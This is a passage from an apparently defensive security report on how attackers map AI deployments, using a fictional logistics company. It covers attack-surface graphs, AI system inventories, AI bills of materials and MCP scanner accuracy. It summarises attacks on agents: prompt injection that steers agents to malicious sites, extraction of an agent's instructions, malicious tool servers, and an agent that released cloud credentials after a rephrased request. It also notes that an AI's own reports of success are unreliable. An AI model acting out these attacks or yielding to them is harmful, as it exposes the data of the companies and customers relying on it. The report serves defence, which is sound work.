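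*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest summary of the dispute. Anthropic said that the systems held some business contact details and basic account records, but that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its AI systems' code or its model weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the programme's rules, and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post* and thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that the risk from connected third-party software was widespread and that Anthropic could have managed it better.

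If Anthropic's account is right, the 12-hour figure excludes several days in which Cathedral may have learned a good deal about its target. The news reports, which rely on a draft of Cathedral's findings, don't separate the time spent finding the route from the time spent using it, or the agents' work from that of Cathedral's staff. The case is therefore weak evidence about the speed of AI reconnaissance. It is better evidence about where an AI company is exposed, because an inventory of only models and the servers running them would have missed the route.

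### Has AI transformed reconnaissance?

Supporters of the claim point first to speed. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware intrusion that an attacker largely automated with AI agents. An intrusion of this kind would normally take human operators about two weeks. The case suggests that defenders may have less time to react, but the estimate covers the whole intrusion, so it doesn't show how much of the time saved came from reconnaissance. The evidence for AI's role also comes partly from the attacker's own statements during negotiations.

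The stronger argument is that AI saves attackers time and money. GTG-1002's operators needed minutes of their own time for hours of work by the agents. Attackers don't always pay for the model, either. Anthropic describes one who used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This matters most for companies like Tarnbeck, which were once protected partly because attackers didn't think them worth an analyst's time.

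There is also some evidence that attackers use AI to combine scattered facts. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to fingerprint email and remote-access systems and to gather information from public sources. The operation used that information to build lists of people to send fake messages. Attackers previously made such lists by hand, so in this example AI reduced the effort more than it added a new ability.

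The same report contains one of the better arguments against the claim. A French-speaking criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords with an existing scanning tool, while a related program gathered GitHub access tokens. Most of this person's confirmed break-ins used credentials from these two sources. The search was ordinary large-scale automation that didn't require a language model. Anthropic itself says criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks before AI.

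Much of the scanning that defenders record also looks like ordinary automation, including the repeated marker names that Rapid7 found on thousands of Ollama servers. This doesn't rule out AI, because an agent that runs a standard scanner sends the same requests as a person who runs it, and an attacker may use a model only to write a script. Tarnbeck's logs would show attackers collecting information, which is the step AI has changed least. They wouldn't show the interpreting, linking and ranking, which would happen on the attackers' machines. Anthropic, by contrast, sees attackers who use Claude but not those who don't use AI.

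A controlled test could avoid both problems. Researchers could give the same network to an agent, a conventional scanner and a human analyst, stop each before any attempt to break in, and compare the systems found, the false links, the time and the cost. None of the cases above provides these measurements, and results from other tests of security agents can't easily replace them. Nie and colleagues, who reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026, found that assessment methods often can't be compared. They also point out that success doesn't show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its permitted scope. An agent that broke in after a lucky guess could get the same score as one that had mapped the network correctly.

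The evidence so far suggests that AI has made it easier to interpret what scanners collect and to decide what to try next, but not that it has transformed reconnaissance. This assessment may soon be out of date, because the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report did not use the company's strongest models in their cyber operations.

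## How attack-surface graphs turn separate findings into paths

Suppose Tarnbeck's security team has listed its problems: a tool server that accepts calls from anyone, a gateway that strangers can reach, and a registry key that may have leaked. The team needs an attack-surface graph to see whether an attacker could get from one of these to another, or to anything Tarnbeck cares about, because the list doesn't show those connections. The graph's nodes are assets, identities and data, and its edges are ways to get from one node to another.

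### Nodes, edges and three calculations

The nodes of the graph are assets (machines or programs), identities (accounts that people or programs act under), and data (whatever the owner wants to protect). Three kinds of edge cover most of an AI deployment. "Can reach" means the network allows a connection. "Can call" means one program accepts requests from another. "Holds a credential for" means whoever controls the first node can log in to the second. In notation, the graph is G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and each edge in E is a pair (u, v) that leads from u to v.

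The table shows a small part of Tarnbeck's graph. For brevity, it merges each account with the program that uses it.

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | can reach | Tool server |
| Internet | can reach | Chat agent |
| Chat agent | can call | Tool server |
| Tool server | holds a credential for | Customer database |
| Internet | can reach | Gateway |
| Gateway | holds a credential for | Model registry |

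A node t is reachable from a node s if a chain of edges leads from s to t. A program can find every reachable node by starting at s and following edges outward until it finds no new nodes. Here the customer database is reachable from the internet by two routes, one directly through the tool server and one that goes through the chat agent first.

A shortest path is the route with the lowest total weight, where an edge's weight might be the attacker's time or effort. The same calculation can find the path most likely to succeed. If the steps are independent and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the whole path succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Phillips and Swiler pointed out in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998) that logarithms turn this product into a sum. If each edge has weight −log pᵢ, the shortest path is also the most likely to succeed, and standard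 programs can find it quickly.

The program looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of edges C with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no path from s to t. The weight c(e) is the burden of removing edge e. At Tarnbeck, removing the tool server's credential would break both routes to the customer database, but the assistant couldn't change bookings without it. Every other cut would also separate the assistant from its customers or its tools. Tarnbeck can therefore close the direct route, but on the route through the chat agent it can only restrict what the agent can do.

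This simple graph treats every edge as sufficient by itself, but a step often requires several conditions at once. For example, an attacker with a leaked registry key also needs a connection to the registry, so a more accurate graph has to record which conditions must hold together.

### From MulVAL to graphs of agents

Phillips and Swiler, who credit their colleague Fred Cohen with the basic idea, used nodes to represent stages of an attack, such as "the attacker has a user account on machine M". Their design combined templates of known attacks with a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills, but they had not yet built a graph of realistic size. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes later work, including a method by Sheyner and colleagues that generated the graphs automatically. Each node in that method represented the state of the whole network, so the number of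 nodes could grow exponentially.

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, avoided this by using logic. MulVAL takes facts, such as which programs a machine runs and which of them have known flaws, and applies rules to them. Each rule has a conclusion that holds if all its conditions hold. One of the original 24 rules, in simplified form, is:

can_reach(attacker, B) if controls(attacker, A) and network_allows(A, B)

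An attacker who controls machine A can reach whatever the network lets A reach. The rules describe general methods of attack, so a newly reported flaw usually requires changing only the facts, not the rules. Once the facts were in place, the analysis took seconds for networks of thousands of machines. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found a breach of the access policy, which the administrators then fixed.

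MulVAL had no rules for language models. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) added facts about which agent takes input from users, which tools each agent has, which agents pass their output to others, and which model each one runs on. They tried this on two applications. In a trip planner made of three agents, an instruction in the traveller's request sent the second agent to a malicious website, and the third put a dangerous location in the itinerary. In an email responder, the attacker began with reconnaissance, sending test emails, noticing that only some got replies, and inferring that an agent was sorting the messages. The attacker then got that agent to disclose its own instructions.

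ATAG's graphs contained every step of both attacks. This is weak evidence that the method finds unknown paths, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules to describe these particular attacks. The result does show that the older logic can represent an attack chain in which no program has an ordinary software flaw.

Current products extend the same idea to live systems. Microsoft (2026) describes paths that lead from an exposed programming interface through an agent to sensitive data. In July, SpecterOps (2026) added Microsoft's agent identities to BloodHound Enterprise, a program that maps paths across cloud accounts, code repositories and office networks. MulVAL is also still used. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) generates graphs with it and passes them to an AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses.

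Some newer graphs record what has happened instead of what could happen. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) adds an edge whenever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool and a document database. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) reconstructs intrusions and adds an edge only if an entry in the evidence supports it. Such a graph is more trustworthy for investigating an incident, but it can't show Tarnbeck a route that nobody has used yet.

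### Two paths into Tarnbeck

A graph can help to choose between fixes, as this example with invented probabilities shows. Path A runs from the internet through the open tool server to the customer database. An attacker discovers the tool server with probability 0.9, and the later steps are certain to succeed, so the path succeeds with probability 0.9. Path B runs through the gateway to the registry. The attacker discovers the gateway with probability 0.9, finds a leaked key with probability 0.2, and can use the key on the registry with probability 0.5, so the path succeeds with probability 0.09.

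If the two paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that both fail:

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.09) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.909

Tarnbeck is considering two measures. Hiding hostnames would lower the chance of discovery on both paths from 0.9 to 0.5. Requiring a login on the tool server would stop 98% of callers on path A.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | At least one succeeds |
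|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.909 |
| Hidden hostnames | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Login on the tool server | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.106 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.05 | About 0.06 |

The login is much more effective here, but that result depends on the assumed numbers. If hiding hostnames lowered discovery to 0.05, the total would be 0.055 and the ranking would reverse. If the login stopped only 80% of callers, the total would be 0.254. The assumed 98% is also an average over all callers, and a determined attacker may be more likely than most to have a stolen password. Hiding hostnames becomes less effective as more people search. If five attackers each have an independent 50% chance of finding the tool server, the chance that at least one finds it is 97%.

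Treating the two discoveries as independent affects the total less than one might expect, even though a scanner that finds the tool server would probably find the gateway too. If a single discovery step covered both, the total would be 0.9 with no measures and still about 0.106 with the login.

The value of one fix can depend heavily on the others. Replacing the leaked key today would lower the total only from 0.909 to 0.9, but replacing it after Tarnbeck adds the login would lower the total from 0.106 to 0.018. When each fix affects many edges, choosing the best set within a budget is computationally hard. Phillips and Swiler suggest a simple approximation that repeatedly picks the fix with the most benefit for its cost, recalculating after each pick. The total also gives equal weight to a stolen customer database and a stolen model, so Tarnbeck might want to weight them differently.

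### Shared credentials, choke points and agents

Permissions that look reasonable one at a time can be dangerous together. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied attacks in which an intruder on one machine uses the accounts logged in there to take over other machines, then repeats the process. They graphed the machines, accounts and groups of one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, and found that an attacker could start from almost any machine and compromise many more.

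Heat-ray looked for small sets of edges to remove, using a method related to the minimum cut. An administrator accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the program learned which kinds of change would stop people doing their jobs. The team calculated that a few hours of this cut by 96% the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start, but no attackers tested the result. The same problem could arise on a small scale at Tarnbeck if the tool server and a nightly backup script shared a database account. Anyone who found the script's password would then have the same database access as the tool server, even after Tarnbeck added a login to the tool server.

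Microsoft's *Overview of attack paths* describes a choke point as a node where several paths meet on the way to something valuable. Tool servers tend to become choke points. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without a further check, and someone who takes over the server gets the combined permissions of all the tools. Operators can add checks for individual tools, but the server still holds all the credentials. This is another reason to move Tarnbeck's query tool to a separate server, which would split one choke point into two less powerful ones.

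Securing a choke point is a good place to start, but it doesn't necessarily block every path. If 90 of 100 paths to a database run through the tool server, fully securing that server still leaves ten, any one of which is enough for an attacker to reach the database.

Agents also create edges between systems that a company had deliberately kept apart. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that helps developers and runs under the company's own credentials, so an employee who has no access to a code repository can ask the agent to fetch something from it. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a healthcare governance specialist says that a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with someone who lacks that access, who could then get at the records through the agent. A review of the records system alone would find nothing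 wrong, because only authorised accounts use it.

The effect is larger for a coordinator, an agent that directs other agents. Microsoft warns that whoever controls a coordinator can influence every agent under it, and that some coordinators deal directly with customers. In a graph, a customer-facing coordinator is a node close to the internet with edges to much of the company.

### AEGIS and attack paths built by a language model

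MulVAL can only combine flaws that someone has already entered as facts. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) used language models in *AEGIS* to find the flaws and build the paths for a cyber defence exercise. They work for Singapore's armed forces, where experts had needed up to 30 person-months to write two attack paths for a three-day exercise.

Tung and colleagues first tried two existing AI agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the exercise network of 46 hosts. In three runs each, both agents found hosts, services and possible flaws. One never broke in, and the other broke in every time but never moved on to a second machine. Both therefore fell short after the reconnaissance stage. Tung and colleagues blame decisions that an expert would have made differently, such as rejecting an attack because of a version number without testing it. The model dates from September 2025, so current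 agents may get further.

AEGIS starts with administrator access to every machine, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. It works in four stages:

1. Scripts list the software on each machine and test which machines can connect to which.
2. Language models search public sources for known flaws and attack code, and suggest likely configuration mistakes.
3. An agent tries each attack separately. AEGIS keeps the attack only if a test file appears on the target machine, because a model's own report of success is unreliable.
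4. A search program joins the surviving attacks into paths by carrying them out on the exercise network.

The third stage produces the graph. Each node is a set of machines the attacker controls, with the level of control on each. An edge is an attack that requires some of this access, adds more, and has an estimated chance of success. Because each attempt takes 10 to 20 minutes, the fourth stage can't try every combination. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which divides attempts between promising branches and rarely tried ones and backtracks when a branch fails.

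The organisers used three AEGIS paths and joined two of them into one scenario. Each of six defending teams faced one AEGIS scenario and two made by human experts. Of the 129 participants, 75 gave usable ratings, without knowing which scenario came from AEGIS. Average ratings for learning, engagement, believability and challenge differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations between the AEGIS and expert-made scenarios, well within the margin of 0.5 that the researchers had set for equivalence.

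The attacks differed despite their similar ratings. The AEGIS scenarios compromised three and four machines, while the human ones compromised 11 and 28. AEGIS relied largely on published software flaws, whereas one of the human scenarios used none. AEGIS also needed some human help to avoid detection. Before the exercise began, it found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the organisers had not intended. This accidental result is more relevant than the ratings to a company that wants to find its own weak points. Tung and colleagues did not measure how many workable paths AEGIS missed.

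### How the graphs go wrong

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared predicted attack paths with real attempts. They scanned 199 machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations, ran the results through MulVAL, and recorded what two teams of Swedish security specialists achieved in two days.

| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Machines | Attackers gained full control |
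|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The first row may not show a failure, since the attackers may have run out of time or chosen other targets. The second row is a much clearer failure. On all 34 machines, the attackers used a flaw that the scanner had missed. Adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven predictions. MulVAL still got the other 27 wrong because it assumed that an attack over the network gives only an ordinary user's rights. When Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access as a success, MulVAL predicted all 40 break-ins, but it also flagged the vast majority of the machines that had survived. The test networks were unusually out of date, so these percentages can't be applied to an AI deployment today, but incomplete facts and wrong rules could cause errors in any such graph.

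A graph cannot be more complete than the inventory behind it. Microsoft warns that paths may not appear when data is missing, so an empty list of paths is poor evidence of safety. The calculation for Tarnbeck has a similar gap because it leaves out the route through the chat agent. If a stranger could misuse the tools through the agent with probability 0.1, the total after adding the login would be 0.196 instead of 0.106, and the missing route would account for nearly half the risk.

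Even when an edge belongs in the graph, its probability is usually a guess. Phillips and Swiler therefore advise looking at all of an attacker's near-best paths, because an edge that many of them share is probably a real weak point. ATAG takes its probabilities from published success rates of attacks on particular model versions. Its database had 44 entries, and a model update could make any of them wrong.

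Agents are harder to graph than ordinary software. A database account either has permission to delete a record or doesn't, but an agent may have permission and usually refuse to use it. One agent withheld cloud credentials until Wiz rephrased its request. If a model complies with 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of success. It is therefore safer to draw an edge wherever the agent's credentials allow an action, and to use the model's refusals only to lower the edge's probability. This will produce some paths that never work in practice, as counting any level of access did for MulVAL.

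Published guidance offers little help with this problem. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats. The unpredictability of models had the lowest average score of the nine threat categories, 1.231 on a three-point scale. The ranking is a rough guide, since a language model generated the threats and a single specialist did the initial review.

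An accurate graph is also dangerous if it leaks. Dunagan and colleagues could study only one organisation in detail because the data amounted to "a map for how to compromise these machines". Phillips and Swiler suggested keeping such data in one place and online only during an analysis. Current practice is moving away from such isolation. SpecterOps now lets customers' AI agents query the customers' graphs through MCP, which makes the graphs easier for defenders to use. If a company left the MCP server open, an outsider could query it for the best attack path and skip most of the reconnaissance.

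## Building an inventory of AI systems

An attack-surface graph needs a complete inventory, including systems like the Ollama server that a Tarnbeck engineer tried once and forgot. Compiling the inventory takes more than one source, because each source misses some systems, for different reasons.

### Five places to look

External scans show what a stranger could reach, so their findings are usually the most urgent. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends starting with the external attack surface when using AI to look for flaws. These scans miss everything behind a firewall, any address the company doesn't know it has, and agents that run on someone else's platform. For example, an agent built in Copilot Studio has an address belonging to Microsoft, so a scan of Tarnbeck's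 addresses would not find it.

Cloud account records list the machines, databases and hosted AI services that a company pays for, whether or not they are exposed. The records cover only the accounts that the security team knows about, so they miss a trial server that an engineer rented with a personal card. The record of a rented machine gives its size and address but usually not the programs on it, although an expensive graphics card is a good clue that it runs AI software.

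Network traffic shows which systems are in use and what they connect to. Most of it is encrypted, so an observer typically learns that a laptop contacted a model provider but not which model it used. Recordings miss systems that were idle at the time, and programs whose requests never cross the network because the model runs on the same machine. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, proposes sorting traffic into four groups: traffic from people inside the organisation, from its ordinary automated jobs, from its AI tools, and from outside. The AI tools group is the useful one for an inventory, since an unfamiliar machine in it is probably an unlisted agent.

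Code and configuration repositories can reveal tool servers, model names and the person who set them up. They also contain many projects that nobody deployed, and they omit agents built through a web page. Padilla points out that a live server can differ from its published code because of version differences, added wrapper programs and the operator's settings. Code that requires a login is therefore weak evidence that the running server requires one.

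Employees' machines are the last source. Device-management software can list installed programs, including Ollama, OpenClaw and coding assistants, but it doesn't cover personal phones or contractors' laptops, and it may not detect a chatbot opened in a browser. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites Microsoft research from late 2025 that found 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. That figure counts people, not systems, so it doesn't show how incomplete a typical inventory is.

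A company should probably also ask its staff which AI systems they use, but an engineer who expects a reprimand is unlikely to mention a trial server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the NCSC advises organisations to reduce unapproved AI use instead of trying to eliminate it, and to make staff feel able to discuss it.

AI features inside purchased software can be missing from all five sources. Megas and colleagues warn that such features are not always easy to identify. If the maker of Tarnbeck's booking software added an assistant in a routine update, no new machine or program would appear, and the only notice might be a line in the release notes. Someone therefore has to ask suppliers directly about AI features.

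### What each record should contain

This is how Tarnbeck might record the agent behind its chat page.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of online customer service, and a named deputy | Deciding whether to repair the system or shut it down |
| Purpose | Answers customers' questions and changes deliveries | Telling intended exposure from a mistake |
| Address | Public chat page; internal hostname of the agent | Matching the record to scans and logs |
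| Model | Adapted open model, version 6, reached through the gateway | Checking whether a newly reported problem applies |
| Tools | find_consignment, change_delivery_date, query_tariffs | Judging what a hijacked agent could do |
| Data reached | Bookings, customers' addresses, claims, a copy of staff records | Judging how serious a break-in would be |
| Credentials | Names of the gateway key and the tool server token, never their values | Knowing what to replace after a break-in |
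| Authentication | None for visitors; a key for the gateway | Finding systems that are open to strangers |
| Date last seen | 2 December 2026, in the gateway's logs | Finding records that may be out of date |

The "data reached" field is the hardest to fill in correctly. Someone working from the agent's purpose would write only "bookings". They would find the copy of the staff records only by checking what the query tool's database account can open. The graph can help, because everything reachable from the agent belongs in this field.

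The inventory should record the source of each "date last seen" entry, such as gateway logs that show the system running, because a system seen only in a code repository may never have run. When a system stops appearing, the team should mark its record as unconfirmed and ask the owner before deleting that record, since the system may only be switched off and its credentials may still work.

Much of the work is matching records from different sources. The same server may appear as an IP address in an external scan, an instance ID in the cloud records, a hostname in the traffic logs and a project name in a repository. The team also has to decide what counts as one system. If one person counts an agent and its tool server together and another counts them separately, their totals will differ even though both are correct.

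### Estimating what is missing

Two overlapping lists can give a rough estimate of how many systems are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a company larger than Tarnbeck runs an outside scan and finds 40 AI systems. Its cloud records show 60, and 30 systems appear in both lists. The scan therefore found half of the systems in the cloud records. If it is equally good at finding the systems that the cloud records miss, its 40 must be half of the total, which makes 80. In general, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of systems on both, and N is the estimated total:

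N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 60 / 30 = 80

The company knows of 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 systems, so about ten are missing. Chance alone could move the estimate by about ten in either direction, so anywhere from almost none to about 20 systems might be missing.

That range is valid only if being on one list doesn't make a system more likely to be on the other. For AI systems, it usually does, because official projects tend to have a known cloud account, a company hostname and a listed address, while quick experiments often have none of these. The invented figures below show what happens if the company really has 100 systems, half of them official projects and half quick experiments.

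| Kind of system | True number | Outside scan | Cloud records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 50 | 30 | 45 | 27 |
| Experimental | 50 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | 30 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 60 and 30 as before, so the formula again gives 80. But 30 systems are missing instead of 10, and 28 of them are experiments. Most of the overlap comes from official systems that are easy to find by any method, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are.

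Estimating each kind separately corrects this. The formula gives 30 × 45 / 27 = 50 official systems and 10 × 15 / 3 = 50 experimental ones. The second estimate is very unstable because it depends on an overlap of three systems; with an overlap of two, it would be 75.

No calculation on these two lists can correct for systems that could not appear on either. If the company also had 40 AI programs on employees' laptops, the scan and the cloud records would miss all of them and the estimate would not change.

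A third source can reveal that an estimate of the total is too low. Suppose 70 systems are listed and the estimated total is 80. If that estimate is right, about seven in eight of the running systems found by searching code repositories should already be listed. If the search finds 20 and only ten are listed, treating the 70 listed systems as the first sample gives a new estimate of 70 × 20 / 10 = 140, so the earlier one was probably much too low.

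Some mistakes push the estimate up instead. If the team fails to recognise five of the 30 matches, the formula gives 40 × 60 / 25 = 96. Making the lists weeks apart also raises the estimate, especially for short-lived servers, because systems deleted in between can't match. The two sources should also cover mostly the same kinds of systems. Cloud records and a survey of laptops would hardly overlap, so the estimate would be far too high.

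For these reasons, the estimate is best used as a warning. If it is high, someone can check whether poor matching is the cause. A low estimate is weak evidence that the inventory is nearly complete.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, in which each component can have its own list of components.

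Two file formats are in common use. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, lists AI models alongside ordinary software components. Each model can have a model card describing its task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. These cover details such as how a model was trained and how autonomously it operates. The two formats overlap so much that the choice usually depends on which one a company's suppliers and existing tools support.

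A format provides the fields but doesn't settle which ones people should fill in. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a minimum list in seven clusters. One cluster describes the bill itself, including who made it and when. The others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The model cluster includes the licence, the model's lineage and a hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The group considered making an AI system's degree of autonomy a separate element but decided against it, though it recognised that autonomy affects the damage a compromise could do.

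A bill of materials lists what went into a system, but it doesn't show what is running. Suppose Tarnbeck produces a bill for version 14 of its claims model, finds a fault, and returns to version 13. The bill for version 14 is still accurate, but no running system matches it. If Tarnbeck had instead started three copies of version 14, one bill would describe all three, but it wouldn't record who owns each copy or when it was last seen. The forgotten Ollama server has no bill because nobody formally built or released it.

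The dates in a bill of materials don't show whether it still matches the system in use. In the G7 list, the timestamp records when the bill's data last changed, and another element records whether the bill was generated before, during or after the software was built. CycloneDX can also label a bill as describing a system in operation, but the description covers only one day.

The two records are most useful together. If researchers find a hidden backdoor in a public model, the bills of materials show which of Tarnbeck's systems include that model, and the inventory shows where they run and whom to call. A program on the server can connect the two records by computing the hash of the installed file and comparing it with the hash in the bill. A matching hash is much better evidence than the model's name, which anyone can change. The comparison fails if an engineer has compressed the model for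 a smaller machine, because the compressed file has a different hash.

### What official guidance recommends

The main documents on AI inventories from NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the NCSC are all advisory. An organisation may still have binding duties from other sources, such as its regulator or contracts.

NIST's draft profile gives the most detail on what an inventory should contain. In its column on using AI for cyber defence, it recommends including models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. For securing AI systems in general, the same row says only that standard practice applies and that embedded AI may be hard to identify. The fuller list seems right for any AI system, since a customer-facing agent needs keys and permissions as much as a defensive one does. NIST (2026) was still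 developing the profile in May, after receiving more than 1,400 comments on the draft.

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and their Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. It recommends a registry of third-party components and a trusted registry of agents, each agent with its own cryptographic identity and authorised roles. It also advises organisations to periodically compare the agent registry with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent or key that is not in it. Refusing access this way makes the inventory part of the access controls, so keeping it up to date matters much more. If Tarnbeck enforced the rule before its registry was complete, it might block an unlisted agent that staff depend on. It would be safer to log what the rule would block for a few weeks before enforcing it.

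The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which covers tool servers, recommends an inventory of all deployed MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known security concerns. It also recommends regularly scanning the organisation's own networks and comparing each scan with the previous one, because MCP servers may change ports. One aim is to find unapproved servers, so someone has to compare the results with a list of approved ones. Neither document explains how to estimate the number of systems still missing from the inventory.

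CISA and the NCSC also contributed to the G7's minimum list for AI bills of materials, which the G7 describes as not mandatory. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with the NSA and other agencies, covers software generally and replaces a 2021 American list. The G7 presents its AI elements as additions to the general ones, so a company that follows only the AI list would leave gaps.

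The clearest legal duties in this area are European. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. The firm thinks the list could help companies meet at least some of these obligations. Following the list does not by itself ensure compliance, so a company subject to the Act should start from the Act's own requirements.

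### How far to trust automated scanners

If a security team follows the NSA's advice, scanners will add to its inventory automatically. Many MCP scanners also classify servers as dangerous or not, but they are much less reliable at this than at finding servers.

The largest test so far is in *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers wanted to test scanners on running servers, but most of the available material was code in public repositories. They built a group of AI agents that worked out what each project needed, tried to start it, and repaired whatever failed. They confirmed that servers worked by exchanging real protocol messages with them. The collection has 64,611 unique servers, and the researchers could analyse more than 37,288 of them while they ran.

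Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When people checked a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often gave conflicting results for the same servers.

The share of servers with a real problem could be higher than the share of correct alerts, because one server can have several alerts. If each server had four, and each alert had an independent 45% chance of being correct, about 91% of servers would have at least one real problem. The study used copies that the researchers started themselves, so its percentages describe the scanners and the public code more than servers in companies, where operators may have added a login or a firewall.

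The high share of flagged servers may be a bigger problem for an inventory than the false alerts. If Tarnbeck scanned 30 tool servers and 29 were flagged as risky, the label would hardly help it decide which to examine first. The fields that record each server's authentication and the data it reaches would be a better guide.

Scanners can also miss dangerous servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested scanners on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. mcp-scan detected only four, all with harmful instructions in their tool descriptions. However, it was designed mainly to detect attacks of that kind and dangerous combinations of tools, and the test is more than a year old. A second scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, also had limited success.

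Newer tools seem to do better. *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, which traces how data moves through a server's code before a language model assesses it. The researchers ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, and people confirmed 124 of 150 findings (82.67%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because the team couldn't test some of the unconfirmed findings when they lacked something the server needed. The confirmed share is far above the 21.2% in the study by Oliveira and Fiser, but the two studies used different servers and standards of proof. SCAN-MCP's developers ran this test themselves, and the confirmed share doesn't measure how many flaws the tool missed.

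Zhou and colleagues found only one false positive in 100 on the simpler question of whether a server exists, to which the error rates above don't apply. Tarnbeck could therefore let a scanner create records and update addresses, versions and tool lists without review. It should keep verdicts such as "risky" or "safe" in a separate field, with the scanner's name and the date, until a person confirms them. It should never close a case on the basis of an absence of alerts, given how many malicious servers mcp-scan missed.

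### Protecting the inventory

Like an attack-surface graph, a complete inventory is dangerous if it leaks. It would help an attacker choose targets far more than the public registries that Zenity Labs describes, because it also shows which systems require no login, who owns each one and what data it can access.

The first protection is to keep passwords and keys out of the inventory. For each credential, a record needs only its name and where the company stores it, so that a thief who copies the inventory can't use it to log in.

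The next step is to limit who can read the whole list. At Tarnbeck, system owners could see their own records, and staff who watch the logs could look up any address. Only a few people would be able to export everything or search for every system that lacks authentication, and the inventory would log each time they did. An AI assistant that answers questions about the inventory also needs limits, because if it can read every record, anyone who can get it to summarise them has the whole list.

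Making the inventory too secret would also cause problems. Owners who can't see their records can't correct them, and an engineer who has to request access to register a test server may not bother. Anyone at Tarnbeck should be able to submit a new system, even if they can't browse the others.

Submitting a system should not automatically approve it, however. If Tarnbeck refuses access to every agent outside its registry, anyone who can approve an entry can also let in an agent. A second person should confirm each approval and any change to an agent's permissions. Tarnbeck also needs a recent copy of the registry that staff can reach when the network is down, because they will need the list of owners and credentials most urgently during a break-in. That copy should be protected as carefully as the original.

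## Removing metadata that outsiders do not need

Once an inventory shows who uses each system, Tarnbeck can decide what outsiders should be able to reach. The most effective measure is to take a service off the public internet, which hides all its metadata from outsiders, including fields nobody at Tarnbeck has thought about. Requiring authentication is the second most effective, and a gateway that passes only the requests people need is third. Editing individual fields is the least effective because it protects only the fields someone remembers and leaves the server reachable by outsiders.

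### Taking services off the public internet

An operator can make a program listen only on 127.0.0.1 or a private network address, and set the firewall to block connections from outside. On Tarnbeck's trial server, this means restoring Ollama's local-only default. MLflow also accepts only local connections by default. To let other machines connect, the operator has to change the listening address and list the hostnames clients may use.

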